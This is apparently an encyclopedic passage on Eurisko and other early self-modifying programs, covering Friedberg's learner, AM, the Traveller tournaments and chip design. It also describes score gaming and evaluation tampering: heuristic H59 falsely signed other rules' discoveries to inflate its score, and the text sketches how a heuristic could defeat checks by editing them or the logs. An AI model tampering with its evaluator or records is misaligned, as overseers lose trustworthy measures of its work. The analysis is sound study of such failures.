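# Eurisko and other early self-modifying programs that broke or gamed themselves

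## Programs that rewrite themselves and score their own parts

A self-modifying program can change the rules or code by which it runs. The best-known early one is Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat first conceived in 1976 and described most fully in 1983. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next, and its heuristics could edit one another. Some edits led to discoveries, but others were useless or harmful. One rule earned a high score by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Researchers had similar problems with genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation, recombination and selection on a fitness score; with simulated worlds where short programs copy themselves; and, more recently, with language-model agents that edit their own code.

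A program can easily rewrite itself on almost any computer, but it is much harder to tell whether the change helped, especially when the program scores its own parts.

### How a program changes itself

An ordinary computer holds its instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on, so an instruction can overwrite another instruction as easily as it overwrites a number. John von Neumann used the same idea in his design for a machine that builds copies of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes three units in the design. A building unit reads a tape as instructions and constructs whatever the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape as plain data, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine reproduces, and changing the tape changes the next machine.

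In the most limited form of self-modification, a program edits a table of its own rules. Each row holds a condition, an action and perhaps a weight, and a fixed piece of code, the interpreter, reads the rows and carries them out. Since the interpreter stays the same, a bad edit usually spoils one row and leaves the rest running.

Lenat wrote Eurisko in the programming language Lisp, in which a program is itself a list of the kind that Lisp programs process. The expression `(if (> n 10) (skip n))` is a list with three members. Other Lisp code can replace the `10` with `20`, or `skip` with `keep`, and run the result at once. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Eurisko's heuristics as Lisp objects that the system could generate, modify and test.

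Programs can also change without any part of the system proposing the change. In Tierra, a simulated world of the early 1990s, many small programs share one memory. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, studied it as a population of self-replicating segments of code. Random mutations alter their machine instructions, and variants that copy themselves well become common.

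Ren and colleagues divide a language-model agent into a foundation model, the large trained network, and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a control loop. Either part can change. Rewriting the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo than retraining the model, though they expect retraining to give more stable gains. Rewriting the scaffold also takes very little machinery, because it is a set of files and the model has a tool for editing files. The new version takes effect when the scaffold next loads.

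These methods differ a good deal in how often their edits make sense. Ren and colleagues argue that older systems had to search vast spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights, and that language models shrink the search because they work in natural language. A language model's edit is more likely to run than a random change to a machine instruction, because it resembles something a programmer might have written, but it may still be wrong.

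### Ten rules and one good result

Suppose a program with ten rules finds a proof. Rules 2, 5 and 9 produced the proof. Rule 1 runs at the start of every task, rule 10 saves the finished proof, and the other five ran during the search but contributed nothing to it. All ten rules ran, so the success alone doesn't show which ones to keep. Working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

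Dividing credit equally would reward the seven other rules as much as the three that found the proof. Giving all the credit to the last rule that acted would reward rule 10, which would also have filed a wrong proof. The program could record which rule found what, but this works only while the record is accurate, and the rules in a self-modifying program may be able to change it. Removing one rule at a time and repeating the task is more reliable and takes ten extra runs. But if rules 2 and 5 can each do the other's job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing every combination of ten rules takes 1,024 runs, and testing every combination of thirty takes more than a billion.

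The remaining option is to average over many tasks. Marvin Minsky (1961) gave a simple way to do this in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of the young field. Let *p* be the probability that a machine makes a certain choice, and θ a number between 0 and 1. After a reward, *p* becomes θ*p* + (1 − θ), which moves it a fraction 1 − θ of the way towards 1. After a negative signal, it becomes θ*p*. If θ is 0.9 and *p* starts at 0.5, *p* rises to 0.55 after a reward, then falls to 0.495 after a negative signal. This produces a running average that gives recent results more weight than old ones. The closer θ is to 1, the slower and steadier the learning.

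An average of this kind, applied to the ten rules, should eventually favour those that appear more often in successes than in failures. It would not favour a rule that contributes nothing, unless that rule happened to fire mostly alongside a good one.

Minsky doubted that the method could scale. A game of chess gives a single result, and he asked his readers to imagine that a million decisions had led to it. A machine can give each decision a millionth of the credit if the decisions are nearly independent, but he thought such machines were weak at solving problems for the same reason. Where decisions form hierarchies, he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He agreed with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, that the machine has to break the task into goals and subgoals, so that it can judge its success on each subgoal. Arthur Samuel's checkers program got feedback before the game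 ended. At each move it compared its direct estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from the difference.

The evaluator is the code, data or person that decides how good a result or a part is. Minsky called it the Trainer and pointed out that it need not know how to solve the problem, only how to detect success, failure or relative improvement. In Eurisko's case, a person did much of the evaluating. Jürgen Schmidhuber criticized the program in 1987 for relying heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, repeat this criticism.

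A machine that is to work unattended needs its evaluator inside it. Minsky sketched an extra device that learns which signals from the environment have tended to accompany reward, then issues reward itself when those signals appear, so the machine is rewarded partway through a hard problem. If the device can also learn from the rewards it has issued, the machine can handle chains of subproblems. But this creates a positive feedback loop, in which one self-issued reward helps to justify the next. Minsky warned that the values of such a system "may drift to a 'nonadaptive' condition", and he offered no way to stabilise it.

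### Self-damage, score gaming and evaluation tampering

Take a program that proves theorems, earns one point for each, and can rewrite any of its own files.

Self-damage is a change a program makes to itself that leaves it working worse or not at all. For example, a program might introduce an error while rewriting the routine that loads its rules, and then fail to restart.

The program might instead prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, that 3 + 1 = 4, and so on until it has a thousand points. Every proof is valid and the count is correct, but whoever wrote the scoring rule wanted interesting theorems. This is score gaming, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In this case, the program does it while staying within the rules of its task.

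The program might also open the file that holds the count and write a million there, or change the proof checker so that it accepts anything. Both are examples of evaluation tampering, which means raising a score by changing the evaluator or the records it reads. Tampering is a form of score gaming, since the score rises without the work, but unlike the other form, it requires write access to the evaluator or its records.

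Each failure needs a different remedy. A better scoring rule stops the program from earning credit for the trivial theorems, but the file must also be locked to stop it from editing the count. The obvious defence against self-damage is a backup copy. Self-damage is also the easiest of these failures to notice, because performance drops, whereas gaming and tampering both look like success to someone who watches only the score. One failure can lead to another. For example, if idle rules collect the credit, the program may damage itself by discarding the rules that produced the results.

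None of this requires intention. A source of variation and a habit of keeping whatever scores well are enough.

### Friedberg's learning machine

By 1950, Alan Turing had tried to teach a machine by altering it and rewarding it. *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of evolutionary ideas in computing, quotes his remark that he had taught one "child machine" a few things, by a method "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful". Turing gave no detailed report, but R. M. Friedberg described his own experiments in detail a few years later.

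Friedberg was a medical student at Harvard who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, published in January 1958, he used an IBM 704 to simulate a computer he had designed and called Herman. Herman was connected to a "teacher", which served as the evaluator, and a "learner", which altered Herman's program.

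Herman's tasks were tiny. One was to take two bits from storage, compute their AND (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place. As Minsky described the procedure, a generating device produced a random program of 64 instructions, the machine ran it and noted success or failure, and each success made that program's instructions more likely to appear again in the same locations. Friedberg's 1958 paper gave the principle as choosing, from the instructions that may occupy a location, the one most often associated with a successful result. The machine therefore searched for a "good" instruction for each of the 64 locations more or less without regard to the other 63.

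The machine learned to solve some very simple problems, but by Minsky's account it took about a thousand times longer than drawing a fresh random program at every trial would have. "I am not satisfied by the way it came about," Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson. He said he was as close to his final goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the system by changing the program generator and the scoring, and in some runs they started the machine with a few useful instructions. The system became, in Minsky's words, "only a little worse than chance". The researchers also ran machines without the scoring mechanism for comparison, and concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn.

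Minsky disagreed, although he shared the 1959 paper's view that part of the trouble was what he called the mesa phenomenon. In a hard problem, a small change to a program usually makes either no difference to the result or a very large one, so the landscape of possible programs consists mostly of flat tables with cliffs between them. A search that changes one instruction at a time moves across a flat table and gets no information from its steps. Random search does better there because each new draw lands somewhere else. Minsky thought that every improvement in the 1959 paper could be read as a way of taking larger steps, which would bring the machine closer to random search without showing that it had learned anything.

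Minsky's deeper objection was that an instruction's record of past successes is a poor guide to its value in the next program. An instruction that stores a result is useful only if the instructions before it have computed the right result. In another program, where they have not, the same instruction in the same location is useless. He argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that perform a function together, such as subroutines. Because these groups operate in hierarchies, he did not expect rewards for single instructions to work well.

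The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Friedberg and colleagues found that machines with scoring did better than machines without it, while Minsky pointed out that the scored machines did not beat blind search. These can both be true, because scoring could have helped only by moving the machine off a flat region, without containing any useful information about which instructions were good. Minsky's demand for some better-than-chance results was the fairer test of a learning machine, and by his reading the scored machines never passed it.

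One part of the 1959 work did succeed, and Minsky singled it out. Performance improved when the experimenters split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them one after another, even with no reinforcement mechanism. Simple odds suggest why. If a random program has one chance in a thousand of doing each half of a task, and the halves are independent, a search that needs both at once takes about a million tries on average, while a search that fixes the first half before looking for the second takes about two thousand.

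Friedberg's machine could assign credit badly, but more dramatic failures were unlikely because only the instructions inside Herman, the simulated computer, changed. The teacher and the learner ran outside it and stayed the same. When a bad program failed its trial, the learner went on to the next one. Later programs could change more of themselves. Eurisko's heuristics, for example, could edit other heuristics.

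### Kinds of evidence

Minsky could argue with the 1959 paper because it reported the results of a comparison. Much of what people know about self-modifying programs is based on less evidence.

The main source on Eurisko is a report by its builder, Lenat. He saw the program run and understood its code, so he could describe failures that nobody else witnessed. He also chose which runs to describe, and a single anecdote does not show how often a failure happened. Archived source code and dated printouts can confirm that a rule existed and show what it could change, but they seldom settle what happened in a particular session unless someone kept a log.

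A proof about a credit scheme holds for every program that meets its assumptions, including programs nobody has written, but someone still has to check whether a given program meets them. Controlled experiments can find causes and measure rates because the experimenter changes one thing and counts the results, but their conclusions depend on the comparison chosen, as Friedberg's did.

Researchers have also collected anecdotes about programs that surprised their makers. A good anecdote proves that a failure is possible, and a large collection from separate laboratories suggests that it is not a fluke. Such a collection cannot show how often these failures happen, because few people record the runs where nothing odd happened.

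## How Eurisko worked and what it achieved

Lenat built Eurisko to overcome the limits of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), which earned him his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. Eurisko was supposed to find new heuristics too, by treating them as another subject to explore.

### AM and its short definitions

In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) traces AM to Lenat's disappointment with his previous program, which had reproduced a well-known thesis project perfectly but could do nothing else. Lenat decided that a specific target had made the job too easy, so he set out to write a program without one.

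AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and a few hundred heuristics. It kept an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by how promising they looked. It took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied to it, and added any new concepts and tasks that came out. One heuristic took a function of two inputs and gave it the same input twice, which turned addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another took the inverse of an interesting function, which for multiplication gave divisors. A third, which looked for extreme cases, then picked out the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour.

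Each concept had a definition, a short piece of Lisp that returned true for anything that fitted the concept. In simplified form, the definition of a set of sets was `(and (set? s) (every s set?))`, meaning that *s* is a set and every member of *s* is a set. To generalise it, AM could replace `set?` with `list?` in both places, which gave the definition of a list of lists. AM then treated the new code as the definition of a concept, opened a record for it, and might later look for examples.

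In *EURISKO*, his main report of 1983, Lenat argued that AM succeeded because it was searching a space of small Lisp programs, and Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced the code for another. He wrote that, seen this way, the success looked "much more like a fluke".

AM's early success faded as it built on its own results. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small edits seldom produced anything sensible. According to Johnson, the share of attempted changes that gave something useful fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which gave poor guidance about numbers. When he added some better ones by hand, the share of useful changes rose slightly. Lenat and Brown recalled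 in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that adding heuristics as another field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward at the time, but Lenat spent the next six years on it.

### Units, slots and scores

Eurisko, whose name is Greek for "I discover", kept a record called a unit for each concept, and each unit held its information in named fields called slots. These are some of the slots in the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko played:

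| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes the gun belongs to |
| Worth | 100, down from 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined in a recent run, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |
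| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile | Lenat made it by editing the unit for nuclear missiles |

The unit has two scores, both from 0 to 1000, because the prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of data inside the program. Worth fell because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to stop energy guns altogether, so ships that relied on them kept losing. MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, and little came of it. Lenat listed several factors in MyWorth, including how compact the unit was, how much computer time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful, but he gave no formula for combining them.

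Eurisko handled part of the credit assignment problem with a slot called MyCreator. When a heuristic produced a new unit, the heuristic's name went into that slot, so other heuristics could later look for patterns in everything that one heuristic had made. By Johnson's account, the rule H59 put its own name in this slot on units that other rules had produced.

Each kind of slot also had a unit. The unit for IsA, for example, listed Examples as its inverse, so when Eurisko filed the energy gun under defensive weapons, it also added the gun to the examples of defensive weapons. Because slots had units, Eurisko could create new kinds of slot the same way it created new concepts. The program's control loop had units too, although Eurisko's attempts to edit the loop always caused bugs.

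Greiner (1981), one of Lenat's collaborators, wrote in the unsubmitted paper *Overview of EURISKO* that essentially everything in the system was explicit and easy to modify, but that the user was still making almost all of the significant changes.

### Choosing a topic, a task and a heuristic

Eurisko ran as three loops, one inside another. Each loop selected something, worked on it, and then reviewed what had happened.

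The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes to hours, or rarely days, of computer time. Lenat wanted it to persist because discoveries tend to come in bursts, and a program that left each field as soon as results slowed would make only superficial ones. Each topic had its own agenda, and Eurisko could split an agenda that grew too long or merge one that was nearly empty with another.

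The middle loop chose a task from that agenda. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) gives an example, a task to find out how an electronic device behaved. It had a priority of 743 and three reasons: the device was taking up a lot of room, it was new and lacked data, and the unit for a related device had called for the task. Before starting the top task, Eurisko checked whether the task's reasons still held. If its priority dropped below that of the next task, Eurisko put it back in the agenda and checked the new top task. Eurisko did not have to recheck the whole agenda, because reasons often went stale but rarely got stronger while a task waited.

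To choose heuristics, the inner loop collected those attached to the concept in the task, or to more general versions of the concept, and tested their conditions. A slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant held a quick test, and IfTrulyRelevant held a slower, more careful one. If both succeeded, Eurisko ran the actions in the heuristic's Then slots. Other things being equal, it chose specific heuristics over general ones, fast ones over slow ones, and those with a high Worth over those with a low Worth, so a heuristic's Worth affected how often it ran.

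After running each heuristic, Eurisko recorded the time and space used and any units created. The record for one heuristic, H65, showed 12 successes averaging 89 seconds each and one failure after 16 seconds. After each task, Eurisko ran a more thorough review of how many heuristics had succeeded, what resources the task had used, and whether the user was likely to still be interested. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time. If one of the new tasks succeeded, Eurisko raised the priority of the original task.

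Eurisko kept separate histories for tasks, heuristics and even single slots. This gave it much better information than Friedberg's learner, whose only feedback was whether a whole run had succeeded. But these histories depended on what counted as a success, and for many tasks Eurisko's own heuristics determined that.

### How one heuristic changed another

Eurisko also represented heuristics as units, with the same kinds of slot as any other concept, so a rule for generalising a mathematical operation could also generalise a heuristic, including itself. One heuristic tried more specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just slow. The heuristic itself fitted that description, so Eurisko ran it on itself. One of the useful results was a narrower rule that tried extreme specialisations of things that were *usually* slow.

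Lenat described one full cycle, which began with a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, so it met the condition of another heuristic, which proposed generalising any operator with a good record. That proposal became a task on an agenda.

When the task reached the top, several heuristics produced new versions of H12. One heuristic created H12′ by changing the main connective in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot from AND to OR. An OR test is easier to pass than an AND test. For example, if two independent conditions each hold in 10% of cases, both hold in 1% and at least one holds in 19%.

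H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the careful test no more often, so all the extra cases were false alarms. The quick test was not noticeably faster either, and Eurisko deleted H12′.

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in any If slot of a heuristic. Another banned generalising the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too broad, since they all came from a single failure. Eurisko gave each only a certain chance of being obeyed and recorded how they performed. It eventually kept the first ban and a variant of the second.

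Eurisko sensibly tried out several possible lessons from the failure of H12′, since one bad result did not show how far the lesson should extend. The program also sometimes ignored these lessons, which mattered because nobody can discover that a ban is wrong if it is always obeyed. Lenat did not report how many trials the surviving rules went through, so the case shows how the method worked but not how reliable it was.

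### Why most early edits failed

The H12 cycle came after years of failure. In 1976 Lenat began by letting AM's heuristics apply to one another, but "time after time, the results were terrible." Each heuristic then had two important slots, IF and THEN, and each slot contained a large block of Lisp, sometimes more than a page long.

AM had edited definitions only a line or two long. Dropping one of two conditions from a short test usually gives a looser test that still makes sense, but dropping a line from the middle of a page of code may leave later lines without a value they need. Lenat found that editing heuristics written as long pieces of code almost always produced rules that were useless or worse.

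His remedy was to break up the blocks. For example, many heuristics printed a message near the end of their run. Lenat created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages there, and took the printing code out of THEN. Eurisko could make similar changes itself. Lenat and colleagues give an example in which many heuristics contained code to check whether the current task was to simulate a particular kind of thing. Eurisko made a new slot, IfSimulating, and H65 then needed only the entry "PhysicalDevice" there, from which the full test could be rebuilt.

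Dozens of specialised slots eventually replaced IF and THEN. The average piece of code in a heuristic's slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Lenat reported that as the code shrank, the old editing operations again began to produce a high percentage of "winners". He and the program kept adding slots, on average one new kind for every seven heuristics Eurisko found.

Slot names mattered as well as length, because each name indicated what kind of code to expect in the slot. Code in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, created new units, usually by copying and changing old ones, and took about ten seconds per unit. An editing rule could use that information, which a page of unlabelled Lisp lacked, to make a suitable change.

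The best evidence for this explanation comes from Eurisko's work on Lisp programs, including its own code. Lenat reported that its automatic programming succeeded only on functions that he had coded as units. The heuristics followed a similar pattern. Lenat and colleagues found that most of the successful new heuristics differed from the old ones in their conditions, and very few differed in their actions. They had also divided the conditions more finely than any other part. In H65, much of the knowledge was still in two large action slots.

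Neither comparison was controlled. The functions coded as units may have been easier to change for other reasons, and Lenat changed much besides slot length in six years. He gave no before-and-after hit rates for heuristics. He also admitted that his wider account of what makes a subject suitable for discovery was circular, because he had drawn his criteria from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. Slot length is still a plausible explanation, and it fits both AM's decline and Eurisko's improvement.

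### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat needed subjects in which the program could do its own experiments. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) points out that a program that proposed a new laboratory procedure would have to wait for a person to carry it out. A computer could play out games by itself, so they involved no such delay.

Lenat chose the Trillion Credit Squadron competition of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Battles depended much more on fleet design than on tactics. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain 100 ships.

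Lenat entered 146 units by hand, covering weapons, armour, types of damage and the idea of a game. He also supplied a respectable starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. This fleet was close to what the game's designers considered optimal after modelling the problem on a computer, and to what most other players brought.

Eurisko altered the fleet, at first at random, and simulated battles between the versions. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Afterwards, Eurisko listed the differences between the winner and the loser, wrote rules that would each have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it tested them by designing new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then making those fleets fight, to work out which difference had decided the original battle.

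Smaller ships soon proved better than large ones, and it helped to have more of them with more armour. Eurisko's most general rule was to choose a value close to the extreme, but not quite at it. The final fleet had 96 of a possible 100 ships, and its main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. collins355's forum transcript in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* lists 75 heavily armoured missile ships in the main battle line and ten small craft carried inside other ships.

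The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. No one connected with the program, including Lenat, had played the game before. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5, which left 81 ships against 15. The second exchange left 70 against 11, the fourth left 46 against 1, and the fifth ended the battle. Most later opponents gave up early, one of them without firing a shot, and Eurisko's fleet won the tournament.

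The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, for instance, so there was no longer any reason to include the tiny, almost unhittable ship that Eurisko's fleet had carried. The old design was now useless, but most of Eurisko's general rules about the game still held. It designed a new fleet of very fast ships with no armour and won again. Lenat and colleagues also report a win at a regional tournament in February 1982, where the organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days in advance. Victory there depended on the monetary value of the damage done within 40 exchanges of fire. Eurisko designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defences, so the fleet could send out one in each exchange, lose it, and still come out ahead on damage.

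These later wins are better evidence of learning than the first. A single good fleet could have been a lucky find from a long search, but producing another in two days under different rules suggests that the program had kept something useful from its earlier battles. According to Johnson, Lenat said the organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped competing.

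### How much of the win was Lenat's

By August 1982, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computer time to design fleets on a Xerox machine built to run Lisp. Lenat went through the results after about every 12 hours of running, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and raised the scores of those he understood and liked.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest, and sometimes caught faulty design rules that would otherwise have wasted a lot of time.

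In one simulation, a fleet lost everything except a tiny lifeboat, which the enemy could not hit in round after round. Lenat and colleagues say that Lenat noticed this one morning, that Eurisko had not fully registered its significance, and that they made sure to include such a ship in the final fleet. In the last match, Lenat explained to his opponent that, if the battle went badly, he could leave this ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

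The 60/40 split is Lenat's estimate, and there was no run without him to compare it with. Lenat, who understood Eurisko's code, also reviewed its work daily and removed the rules that looked wrong. Because Eurisko modified itself for perhaps 12 hours at a time between reviews, its tournament wins are weak evidence of how it would have done over a month on its own.

### Loopholes as the right answer

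Some of Eurisko's best ideas came from the game's rules rather than from naval warfare. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat wrote that the aim was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare", so the design did what he wanted, even though it looks like score gaming. He had picked the game partly because such a long, artificial rulebook was bound to have gaps that human players would miss by relying on analogies with real warfare. The same design would have failed if a navy had asked for a fleet to build, because carrying two spare sailors doesn't make a real warship safer.

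Eurisko also did not interfere with the judging. The organisers ran the tournament, and the fleet had to beat opponents whom neither Lenat nor the program had chosen, so the result is more convincing than any score computed inside Eurisko. If the program had merely exploited a mistake in Lenat's simulator, its fleet would probably have lost in San Mateo.

### Mathematics and chip design

Eurisko first worked on the set theory that AM had started with. Lenat and two colleagues condensed AM's 243 heuristics into 50, and Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. It later had about 200 mathematical concepts, including some from number theory. In about 500 hours it examined another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, which people later confirmed. The interesting ones included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute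 an inverse function if the program would need it even once. Eurisko derived this from the long time it had spent finding factors.

Lenat was still disappointed, because none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored the area too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

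The chip work was more successful. Lenat and William Sutherland worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who was developing chips with several stacked layers of circuits. Hardly anyone had experience designing such chips, so there were few human rules to copy. Lenat and colleagues first had Eurisko combine basic semiconductor materials, and it soon rediscovered familiar devices such as the transistor. They were not impressed, because they had chosen the building blocks with those devices in mind.

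They then represented a device as a small three-dimensional stack of tiles, each made of metal, insulator or one of three kinds of silicon. Eurisko first generated stacks without heuristics, one every 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. With about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per device, but about one in 10 was valuable. On these figures, the time to find a valuable device fell from two and a half hours to five minutes.

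Most of the early success came from one heuristic, which made structures more symmetrical. Six of its first twelve designs were valuable. One was a device Gibbons had already invented independently. Another computed the logical functions NAND and OR at once in a compact unit that could be packed side by side and in stacks. Gibbons built a working version of it in April 1982.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Elsewhere in the same article, the hit rate without heuristics is given as below one in a billion. That can't be a direct count, because generating a billion devices at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours, and the team reported generating only thousands. The first reported rate with heuristics was based on very few designs, and a year later Lenat put it at about one in 500. Either the early run was unusually lucky or he had become stricter about what he counted as interesting.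 Even at one in 500, if each device still took 30 seconds, a useful one would turn up about every four hours, which is no faster than the unguided search at one in 10,000. The fabricated device is stronger evidence than any of these rates because it worked outside the program.

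## The failures Lenat reported

Eurisko's heuristics could edit one another, the records behind their scores, and much of the Lisp code that ran them. In 1983, Lenat reported faults involving all three kinds of edit. He gave only a paragraph each to the two best-known cases and mentioned the rest while describing other parts of the program.

### H59 and the list of discoverers

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, and its Worth quickly rose to 999 out of 1000. By comparison, the unit for set union, a basic idea in Eurisko's mathematics, had a Worth of 650. Lenat and his colleagues eagerly examined the new rule but couldn't see what made it so good. After watching it run, they eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

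Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, adds that the rule did nothing useful. He says it signed concepts, while Miller and Drexler (1988) say in *Comparative Ecology* that it signed heuristics. They explain that Eurisko rated H59 highly because the rule appeared to have created other highly rated things. According to the entry on Eurisko on the forum LessWrong, the signatures would also have caused the program to use the rule more often. Each extra run would have given H59 another chance to sign something.

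By these accounts, H59 tampered with its evaluation by putting false entries in the records Eurisko used to calculate Worth. It did not write 999 into its own Worth slot or change the calculation, which could itself have been correct. Checking the conjectures would not have exposed the problem, because other rules had really made them and some were good, so Lenat's group had to watch the names being entered in the records.

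H59's extreme score helped the researchers because it made them curious. If H59 had put its name on only one conjecture in ten, its Worth might have settled at about 600 and attracted no attention.

The false signatures could also have misled the rest of the program. H59's record looked good enough for Eurisko to try new versions of it, as it did with H12, but Lenat did not say whether this happened.

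### Why Lenat locked part of the program

Lenat wrote that this kind of cheating turned out to be particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added.

Lenat could have added a check that compared each new signature with a log of which heuristic was running at the time. But a heuristic could have got past it by editing the check, writing to the slot through another function, or altering the log. A second check to guard the first would have had the same weaknesses. If a rule that signed falsely also happened to disable the check, its score would have risen and Eurisko would have kept it, even though no heuristic had worked out how to defeat the check.

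Lenat's remedy was a small protected meta-level, code that the rest of the system could not modify. This gave up part of his original design, in which the system could edit rules about rules like any other rules.

He did not list what the meta-level contained. Locking the scoring code would not have been enough, because H59 changed a slot, and heuristics had to write to slots to do their work. The protected code would probably have had to fill in the discoverers' names itself and block later changes. To do that, it would also have needed a reliable record of which heuristic was running, since a heuristic that could alter this record could still be credited with another's work.

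Miller and Drexler objected that such a lock solves the problem only if it covers everything that assigns value. A major part of the system then cannot develop beyond its first design, and Eurisko loses much of the flexibility that Lenat wanted when he moved on from AM.

Miller and Drexler expected heuristics to start rewarding each other if the lock covered less. Suppose heuristic J regularly gives heuristic A a high score. If A happens to increase J's influence, J's scores will count for more, and A will benefit without signing anything falsely. Miller and Drexler called this a "kickback", although A's action increases the weight of J's scores and doesn't change how J scores A. They predicted this from evolutionary reasoning and did not report an example from Eurisko.

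They also pointed out that Lenat kept changing even the protected heuristics, according to the behaviour they encouraged. He gave computers to the versions of Eurisko he thought most promising. Lenat was therefore the final evaluator, and the heuristics could not edit his judgment.

### The heuristic that deleted itself

Eurisko also produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, which Lenat called part of a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko eliminated it among the first, which ended the problem.

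Richard Forsyth, in a retelling that Ralph Kenyon reproduces on his website, says Eurisko had found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own. That was probably true, but the new heuristic would have deleted the good machine-made rules along with the bad ones. Forsyth says the heuristic erased itself before any other rule. Lenat says only that it was among the first rules deleted, so Eurisko may have lost a few others before the deletions stopped.

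The damage depended on the order in which Eurisko deleted the heuristics. Lenat did not say how many machine-made heuristics existed at the time. As an example, suppose the program held the 11 valuable ones from its 500 hours of mathematics and the newer deleting rule, and removed them one at a time until the deleting rule was gone. Starting with the newest would remove only the deleting rule, while starting with the oldest would remove all 11 others first.

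In a random order, the deleting rule would have a 1 in 12 chance of going first and a 1 in 4 chance of being among the first three. On average, Eurisko would lose five or six of the other 11 rules. If Eurisko started with the rule of lowest Worth, a high score would have kept the deleting rule running longer and made the damage worse.

Even the worst order of deletion would have left Eurisko with its hand-written heuristics, so it could have started again. A rule that applied to every machine-made heuristic except itself would have been more dangerous, because it would have stayed in the program and kept deleting new heuristics as they appeared.

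This was self-damage, and Lenat did not credit any safeguard with stopping it. The bans Eurisko imposed after H12′ failed were more cautious, because it could relax them later. A deleted heuristic can no longer produce evidence that it is useful.

### Edits to Lisp code

The units for Lisp functions gave Eurisko a way to change the code it ran on. Lenat had made units for 200 common functions in Interlisp, the dialect he used, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. Two of the Interlisp functions were `EQ`, which is true if two expressions refer to the same object in memory, and `EQUAL`, which is also true if they refer to separate objects with the same contents. Two separately built copies of the list `(A B)` are `EQUAL` but not `EQ`.

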